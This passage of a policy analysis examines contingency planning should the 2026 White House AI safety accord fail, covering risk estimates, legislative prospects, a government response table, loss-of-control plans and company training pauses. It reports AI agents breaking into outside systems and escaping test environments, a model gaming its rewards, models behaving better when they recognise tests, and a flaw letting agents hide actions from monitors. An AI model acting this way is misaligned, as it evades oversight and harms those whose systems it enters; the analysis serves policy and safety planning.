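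For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 14 to 17 per cent for governance failure and competitive dynamics, a range the text gives for the two together. The estimate for competitive dynamics alone was 16.6 per cent, so governance failure was presumably about 14.

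That 14 per cent is the experts' average estimate of the chance that governance failure will cause a catastrophe by 2030. The chance that governance will fail could be far higher, since weak rules may not lead to catastrophe for years. The estimate also doesn't measure the chance that companies will break their promises or that Congress will pass no law, so it can't be used for any branch of the probability tree.

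The experts also rated a second future, in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate for governance failure then falls to between 5 and 10 per cent, judging by the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues report. The drop is hard to interpret because assuming that governments make sensible efforts already rules out part of the failure.

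The figures may be too high. The experts had no track record as forecasters, and some had volunteered, perhaps because they were worried. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although they used far stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, which the study's average does not show.

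### What have governments done after other shocks?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, compares the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. It argues that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The table also includes three American cases from outside the study.

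| Shock | What existed beforehand | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic medicine kills about 100 Americans, 1937 | A stalled bill, first introduced in 1933 | Drug companies must test new medicines for safety before selling them | About 9 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | More than a decade of stalled bills | A federal law on preventing and paying for oil spills | 17 months |
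| Financial crisis, 2008 | Central banks, finance ministries and an international forum of regulators | The Dodd-Frank Act in the US; stricter international rules on bank capital | 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to Dodd-Frank |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | A system of background checks for some gun sales | No major federal gun law; wider checks won 54 Senate votes and needed 60 | A narrower law passed in 2022, after another school shooting |
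| WannaCry, 2017 | A new national cyber centre in Britain; no international body in charge | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises; little changed internationally | Within a few years |
| Covid-19, 2020 | A World Health Organization without powers of enforcement | A pandemic agreement with important commitments missing or non-binding | More than 5 years |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the experts in the field, and institutions that can act already exist. Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises they studied, with between 19 and 36 million excess deaths, but governments argued about its origin and blamed one another.

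Having a draft ready in advance also helps. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had drafted the text years before other countries were ready to agree to it. The drug and oil spill laws fit the same pattern. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whom the Chatham House team cite, found that disasters tend to lead to more legislation when an organised group is ready to press for it. American scientists and engineers did this after earthquakes. No comparable group lobbied after hurricanes, which led to less legislation.

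Undeniable harm, a ready bill and public support are not always enough to produce a law. All three were present after the Sandy Hook shooting, when polls found that about 90 per cent of Americans supported background checks, but a minority of senators still blocked the bill. Dodd-Frank passed the Senate with 60 votes when one party held the presidency and large majorities in both houses.

These cases are more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating a probability. Wilkinson and colleagues derived their conditions from three well-remembered crises and have not yet tested those conditions on any others. Their claim that WannaCry helped to clarify what states must not do in cyberspace is also doubtful, because the United Nations norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack. To estimate the chance of a law after an incident, someone would have to list all comparable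 shocks, including the many that people have forgotten because nothing followed, before looking at the outcomes.

### How did expectations hold up in 2026?

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues named loss of control over an AI system as a possible crisis. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed, within a few weeks of one another, serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a research institute. But Wilkinson and colleagues had described a scenario without giving a date or probability, so we can't score it as a forecast.

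It is also hard to say whether their conditions predicted what came next. The break-ins were in cybersecurity, a field with trusted experts and established institutions, which should have favoured new rules. But the harm fell on a few companies and was far smaller than that of a financial crisis. By early December the United States had a voluntary accord and no binding federal law, but their account would have been consistent with a new law as well.

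Polymarket's forecast of 13 per cent has held up better. With less than four weeks of the year left, Congress had passed no AI safety law, and if none passes by the end of the year, the forecast will score 0.017. The price dates from before the summer, so it doesn't show whether traders could judge how Congress would react to the incidents. A price from August would be a better test of that.

The September accord looks obvious only in hindsight. Trump opposed regulation, the companies wanted to be seen acting, and the 2023 pledges provided a model, but in August those facts would also have fitted an executive order, a weak federal law that overrode state laws, or no action. Nobody seems to have published a probability for a voluntary accord beforehand.

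The November elections were partly predictable. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so a Democratic House was a reasonable bet years in advance. But no base rate would have led a careful forecaster to expect Democrats to go from 47 Senate seats to 56.

The most telling example of how governments respond to a shock may be one that no AI safety planner had in mind. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected a woman close to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of working for Chinese intelligence. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were soon trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, using language from at least four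 existing bills. The shock had again revived drafts that were already written, but these concerned exports to China and would do nothing about a company that broke a safety promise at home.

### What are the prospects in the new Congress?

The Democrats who take over in January have public support on AI. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A September poll found 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

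Despite public concern, lawmakers have not agreed on a bill. Proposals range from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and AP found no consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones, and about who should write the federal rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI.

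Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. With every member voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Congress has overridden only about 7 per cent of the vetoes it could vote on, and it overrode one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term.

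No AI safety bill has reached the president's desk, so nobody knows what he would sign. AP reports that he favours self-policing and has bristled at anything that might hold back the industry. But he also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which requires a law that he signs. Democrats could offer to support this in exchange for real safety standards. That bargain has looked less likely since Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might instead match their bills to the White House's March framework, which includes protecting children and limiting electricity prices. Those measures may be easier to pass, but they have little to do with a failed safety commitment.

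Another route is the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents are reluctant to veto. It was also the only bill Congress passed over Trump's veto in his first term. A short provision on reporting AI incidents could be added to it, though a whole regulatory system probably could not.

A new incident could change a safety bill's chances more than any single negotiation, because it would affect every stage at once. Suppose a bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing the House, a 50 per cent chance of then passing the Senate, and a 40 per cent chance of becoming law once it reaches the president. With these invented figures, its overall chance is 18 per cent. If a serious incident raised the three figures to 95, 75 and 70 per cent, the overall chance would be about 50 per cent.

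States may well act before Congress, as Lau and colleagues expect. In November, Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and they now hold 30 governorships. When one party holds the governor's office and both chambers, the opposing party can't veto a bill, and most state legislatures have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule.

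## What would a government's plan for a failed White House accord contain?

Officials planning for the accord's failure know more than the British officials who planned for a pandemic. They know which companies made promises, what they promised and, since 3 December, the deadlines. The White House has not announced what will happen if a company misses a deadline.

### What the six companies agreed

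The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
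2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

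Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The closing lines are firmer, with the signatories adding that their companies "are committed to doing this", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

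The dates came two months later, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended in its place. CNA reported these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

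Semafor thought the deadlines added "heft" to the agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make some failures easier to spot. But the companies only have to hire an auditor by the end of December, and none of the announced dates is for finishing the audit. A company whose board committee never meets could also say it had aimed to hold the meeting.

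The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of Trump's announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due by 1 February, one day after the companies' last deadline, so its writers may have to finish before they know whether the companies met it.

### Should the companies police themselves?

Business Standard reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". His main argument against stricter rules is still the race with China. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that existing law already punishes companies for neglect, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Critics reply that this law applies only after someone has been harmed. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency.

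The National Law Review makes a better argument for the accord's design. Developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and a law that prescribed every safeguard would soon be out of date. A duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them could last much longer. But this argument supports compulsory audits just as well as voluntary ones.

Nobody has defined what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the companies, and outside checks on their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter standards would probably bring it business.

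Critics who don't sell audits have similar complaints. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. It also reports that the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies also decide how far their own oversight extends. The federal government could borrow from California, where new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

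### What has to go right

The accord rests on at least four assumptions:

1. The signatories will do what they promised on time, and will keep doing it when it becomes expensive.
2. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays will examine the most dangerous parts of its work and report what it finds.
3. No company outside the accord will put so much pressure on the six that they give up their restraint.
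4. Controls that work as intended will prevent serious harm.

All four assumptions are "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" in assumption-based planning, meaning that the accord depends on them and they could plausibly fail. The first could fail through missed promises or open withdrawal, the second through compliance in name only, and the third through defection. If the fourth fails, the companies could do everything they promised and still cause a disaster.

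### A worked example of a plan

This table shows an invented plan for the US government, with illustrative trigger values and response times. No agency has adopted it. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models.

| Failure | Signpost | Trigger | Who verifies | Who decides | First response | Next step if that fails | Stand down when |
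|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company does not perform its promise | It cannot name its auditor by 15 December | It has no signed audit contract by 31 December | CAISI, from the contract | Commerce Secretary | Send a private letter with a new deadline of 15 January | Publish the company's status, then pause new federal purchases of its models | The auditor confirms that work has begun |
| A company complies only nominally | Its auditor's remit is much narrower than its rivals' | The remit omits a risk or stage named in the accord, without good reason | CAISI, from the remit and an interview with the auditor | Commerce Secretary | Give the company 30 days to widen the remit | Require a full audit for new federal contracts | The auditor has tested the missing parts |
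| A company openly withdraws | Firm promises in its documents become aims | It leaves the accord or drops one of the four layers | A records officer who keeps every old version | A named leader of the task force | Ask for written reasons within a week, and talk to the other five separately | Send Congress an audit bill drafted in advance | The company rejoins, or a law covers it |
| A company defects or never joins | An unaudited developer is close to matching the signatories' models | It releases a model that matches theirs in a dangerous ability | CAISI, by testing the released model | The same leader | Invite it to accept an audit within 30 days | Stop federal purchases of its models and ask allies to do the same | It accepts an equivalent audit |
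| The companies comply, but this proves insufficient | Models keep reaching outside systems during tests | An audited model causes serious harm or spreads beyond its developer's control | CAISI, the federal cybersecurity agency and the victims | An on-call official whom the President has authorised in advance | Ask the company to isolate the model at once and hand over its records within 24 hours | Order isolation under the narrowest emergency power that fits | Outside tests show that the company has fixed the fault and no stray copies remain |

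The plan would separate the people who check the facts from those who choose the response. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June after a process that did neither job well. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The restrictions followed within about a day. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that could test such claims and choose proportionate remedies.

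Until Congress does so, CAISI is probably the best available verifier, but it would need a clearer mandate. Trump's June order on testing new models gave it no role, and the Commerce Department would not answer questions about this, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The plan should also exclude Emil Michael, one of the task force's four leaders, from decisions about Anthropic, because he wrote the memo that branded the company a security risk while he was negotiating with it.

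Officials would talk to the companies separately after a withdrawal because joint meetings carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### An auditor with a narrow remit

A company could hire an auditor on 30 December to test its public chatbot's safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and truthfully announce that it had met the deadline. But the accord names four kinds of risk (biological, chemical, cyber and unintended access to other systems) at two stages, training and deployment. The contract would cover only three of those eight combinations. The five it omits include everything before release, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

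CAISI would ask to see the auditor's remit instead of waiting for the audit report, because the remit exists as soon as the auditor signs and the report may take months. It would also interview the auditor without the company present, asking whether the auditor helped design the controls it is about to test, what other work it does for the company, and whether it can report a bad result to the government without the company's permission.

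A company may have signed a narrow first contract in good faith, since companies had only four weeks' notice of the deadline and few auditors know how to examine a frontier model in training. The government's first response is therefore to give the company 30 days to widen the auditor's remit. The company could satisfy this with a dated schedule for covering the remaining items, but not by replying that its training is too secret for any outsider to examine.

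CAISI could not fill all the gaps itself. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the June order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. This testing is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. Testing a finished model would help fill the empty box for unintended access after release, but not the four for training. To fill those, the government would have to require a full audit as a condition of its contracts, which would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to private customers.

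### One company misses the date

If each of the six companies intends to hire an auditor and has a 90 per cent chance of doing so in time, the chance that at least one will be late is 47 per cent. A government that treated every late contract as a betrayal would therefore have the same chance of punishing an honest company in the plan's first month.

The letter gives officials an easy way to find out more. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular company is stalling. If stalling companies miss the December date 60 per cent of the time and sincere ones miss it 10 per cent of the time, a miss raises that chance to 60 per cent, which is high enough to justify a letter but rather low for a public penalty. If stalling companies then miss the second deadline 70 per cent of the time and sincere ones again miss it 10 per cent of the time, a second miss raises the chance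 to 91 per cent and makes the penalty much easier to defend.

The government might also fail to follow up. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department's review of state AI laws, which the President had ordered, was overdue. The plan can guard against this by making action the default. On 18 January the department's website would list the companies that had shown CAISI a contract, unless the Secretary gave a written reason for delay. Officials could then no longer protect a late company by doing nothing.

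The pause in purchases would cover only new contracts, because cutting off a model an agency depends on could hurt the agency more than the company. The company would also get notice and a chance to reply, which one court found the government had denied Anthropic.

### What if everyone complies and a model still does serious harm?

Over the summer, companies had already disclosed escapes from test environments, the signpost for this failure. A government that adopted this plan would therefore appoint its on-call official immediately.

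The worst case is a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three groups of researchers have published plans for this:

- RAND has published several reports on preparing for such an emergency.
- Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, concentrate on limiting what a system could do if something went wrong.
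- Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on what to do once control has gone.

For detection, Stix and colleagues offer three degrees of severity for loss of control, so that officials neither raise false alarms nor miss a warning. A "deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in was probably a deviation on this scale. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out and argues that a response should work even if detection works badly. That is hard to accept because his own responses depend on knowing what kind of incident is under way.

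He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. Against an AI that resists, he wants people to authorise each escalation. But in RAND's exercises, players often did not know at first who or what was behind an attack. A government would be safer preparing both responses and beginning with steps that suit either case.

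RAND's reports seem the most useful on authority. Gruetzemacher summarises one as stressing readiness within organisations and coordination between them, and another as setting out the institutions a government needs first. The accord provides neither. Its highest authority is a committee of each company's board, which could not give orders to a cloud provider or a rival company.

The plans also differ in when they act to contain the danger. Stix and colleagues would act mostly before an incident. For each use of AI, they ask how much is at stake, what the system can access, and what it may do without a person's approval. A system that schedules hospital appointments, for example, needs to read the calendar but not to make payments. Gruetzemacher's measures come after an incident and fall into three classes of increasing severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular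 systems. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the highest extends to cutting off electricity. According to Gruetzemacher, another RAND study examined shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the kind a nuclear explosion produces.

Gruetzemacher's advice on recovery matters most for the table. He advises officials to eliminate the threat before they lift any containment, because hidden copies of the AI could otherwise start again. The plan's last condition for standing down follows this advice. He also recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power in advance, since leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. Stronger supplies would also help if a storm cut the power.

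Suppose an audited model copies itself onto rented computers on a Saturday night. In the first hour, its developer cancels the model's passwords and asks the cloud providers to close the accounts. If any copy is still running after six hours, the on-call official sends the providers an isolation order that lawyers have already drafted. The isolation stays in place until outside experts have searched for other copies. RAND's approach would identify the people to call, Apollo's would have limited what the model could reach, and Gruetzemacher's would keep the providers from reconnecting it too soon. None of the three approaches has been tested in a real loss of control.

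### How does China prepare?

China began with the government's role in an emergency. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. Chinese law sorts emergencies into four grades, which help determine which level of government takes charge. Since November 2025, operators of critical information systems have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI system that broke into other computers could easily cause such an incident.

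This answers some questions that the White House accord leaves open, such as who must hear about an incident and how quickly. But a fast reporting rule only works if someone recognises the danger, and companies in China have made fewer public promises that would help with that. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety policy by the deadline, so an emergency office would have had little public evidence of which test result would make them stop. Fast reporting also depends on officials being willing to pass on bad news. Local authorities concealed or played down the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new coronavirus in December 2019.

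The American approach has nearly the opposite weakness, because companies have detailed policies but there is no settled public plan for acting on them. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. They could start by agreeing on which incidents to report to each other. A shared way to grade incidents involving a runaway model would be useful even if neither country revealed how it trains its models.

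### Would anyone agree that a trigger had gone off?

A company facing a penalty has an incentive to argue about the trigger, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it of breaking California's law. Even simple triggers can be disputed. For example, 31 January 2027 is a Sunday, so officials should decide now whether a board meeting the next day counts.

The plan reduces these disputes by relying on documents where it can, such as by checking whether a contract has been signed. Other triggers require judgement, such as whether an outsider's model "matches" the signatories' in a dangerous ability, or what counts as serious harm. For these, the response can depend on how sure officials are. Suppose a real failure would do 20 units of harm, all of which a response would prevent. If sending a letter does 1 unit of harm, it is worth sending when the chance that the failure is real is above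 5 per cent. A suspension that does 10 units of harm needs a chance above 50 per cent. Officials can therefore send the letter while the company is still disputing the facts, but should wait for CAISI's tests before suspending anything.

This works badly in a fast emergency, when there may be no time for tests. The on-call official would have to act on weak evidence and would sometimes be wrong. Automatic expiry after a short period, such as 72 hours, would limit the damage from a mistake.

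### Does planning for failure invite it?

A public plan for failure could make companies trust one another less, but it also attaches a penalty to breaking a promise. In the assurance game described earlier, a small expected penalty lowers the confidence a company needs in its rival from 50 to 30 per cent. If the plan lowers a company's confidence from 60 to 45 per cent, the company still does best by keeping its promise. Without the penalty, the same drop would lead the company to break its promise. A government that publishes its doubts about the accord should therefore publish the consequences of breaking it at the same time.

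Mild penalties can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as something they could buy. AI companies could similarly treat the private letter as two extra weeks. Each company should therefore get only one letter, and a second missed deadline should lead straight to publication.

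### Can companies game a published trigger?

European carmakers learned to do well on emissions tests without making equally clean cars, and AI companies could learn to do well on audits without making equally safe systems. A company that knew CAISI would count how many of eight items an audit covered could ask its auditor to cover all eight but allow only one day's work on each.

Secrecy creates its own problems. Companies cannot deliberately meet a standard they have never seen, and a penalty based on a secret trigger looks much like a political one. The government already keeps its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In a September letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups urged Trump to publish it.

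The government could instead publish the checklist but keep secret which items it will examine closely. Suppose a company has neglected two of the eight items. If inspectors pick three at random once the company says it is ready, they have a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one neglected item. A second inspection of three randomly chosen items raises the chance to 87 per cent. If the company knew the three items in advance, it could prepare those, and the chance would be close to zero.

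Random checks work less well on the models themselves, because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Inspectors would also need records of what the models did outside tests. The accord does not require companies to share those records with the government, so the most practical way to secure access is through the audit contracts, which the companies are due to sign by 31 December.

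## How can an AI company plan for the same failure?

A company that signed the White House accord can't be sure that the other five signatories will keep to it, and it has less time than the government to find out. Training runs and new safeguards can take months, so the company must commit money and computing power before it knows what its rivals or Congress will do. It can still look for preparations that would help whatever happens.

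### Four futures

Four possible futures cover most of what a company has to plan for:

1. The promises hold. Every signatory hires a serious auditor and holds back unsafe models, so the company's main worry is an accident of its own.
2. Rivals defect and no law follows. A competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and the company must decide whether to do the same.
3. Binding rules arrive suddenly. After a disaster, officials impose within days something they had debated for years.
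4. The government demands fewer safeguards, as the defence department did with Anthropic.

AI companies can face sudden rules without Congress passing a law. The federal government restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice within about five weeks in early summer 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

Three preparations would help in every one of these futures.

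| Preparation | Promises hold | Rivals defect, no law | Sudden rules | Demand for fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records an outside auditor can use | Rivals can trust the company's claims | Customers can see which company is careful | A regulator has evidence on the first day | A court can see why each limit exists |
| A tested way to stop a run | Contains an accident | Contains an accident when no regulator can step in | Lets the company obey an order without shutting everything | Still works if the company loses other safeguards |
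| Named decision-makers, with deputies | Someone acts on a bad test result at once | Someone answers for any decision to lower safeguards | Someone can reply to an order within hours | Someone can answer an ultimatum in days |

Naming a decision-maker takes almost no resources, but monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If that activity took up 30 per cent of a company's computing power, monitoring would take another 6 per cent.

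The company also has to test its stop mechanism. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A company that supplies national security agencies also needs to know which official can approve a shutdown.

The companies' own planning seems to concentrate on laws that could suddenly follow a catastrophe. In October, Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, described executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately rehearsing the aftermath of such an event. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress,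 because the companies want to shape whatever laws follow. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not consider inevitable.

Lobbying makes sense if a law is coming, because legislators often use a bill that is already written, but it does little to contain an accident. The three preparations in the table would also make a new law easier to obey. The proposals that AP lists include continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. A company with good records and a working way to stop its models would already have much of what they require.

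### How the 2026 pauses worked

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence of how companies carry out such plans under pressure. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Rule published in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
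| OpenAI, summer training pause | The Hugging Face break-in, and concern about newer models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour | Only a general promise |
| OpenAI, Astra slowdown, August | Tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Several weeks, varying by task | Each task had to meet the controls | Yes |
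| OpenAI, September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Attempts to break out, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Only a general promise |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
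| Anthropic, hacking tests | Claude models got into outside systems during tests | Outside testers' work on unreleased models; Anthropic's own tests briefly | Resumed by 31 August | Testers had to adopt new safety practices | None that Anthropic cited |
| Anthropic, training pause | The same incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new automatic monitor, or review by a person | None that Anthropic cited |

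OpenAI's summer pause began as an emergency stop on 20 July, when the company shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume. The two-week pause was narrower, and OpenAI stressed that it did not cover all research, training or products.

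The Astra slowdown comes closest to a working if-then commitment. OpenAI's framework had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability in advance. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI therefore acted on a suspicion, as a careful buffer requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and said the company judged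 its safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI could cite only much vaguer commitments for its summer pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work that poses an "unacceptable safety risk", and says the pause acted on this promise. Nobody outside the company could have used that wording to predict when it would pause, or for how long.

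There is less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its release. OpenAI had written earlier that month that models with Astra's hacking ability needed a very high standard of alignment, so the decision was at least consistent with that.

Anthropic's pauses went beyond what it said its rules required. In mid-August it said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had already restrained itself before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems,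 and restored each of those only after fixing it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, probably by mistake. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks later.

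A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

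### What the pauses lacked

According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Only the Astra slowdown had a specific published trigger. OpenAI developed many of its conditions for resuming while the work was on hold, when every week of delay was costing it money. In each case where the reasons are public, the company itself judged whether it had done enough. Neither OpenAI's August posts nor Anthropic's name the person who ordered any of the pauses.

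OpenAI has since adopted a better rule for individual training runs, which makes stopping the default. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If each step takes the full time, the run stops about an hour after the monitors first detected the activity.

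Such a rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments, which left flawed environments in use. A company could guard against this by having someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed warnings every week.

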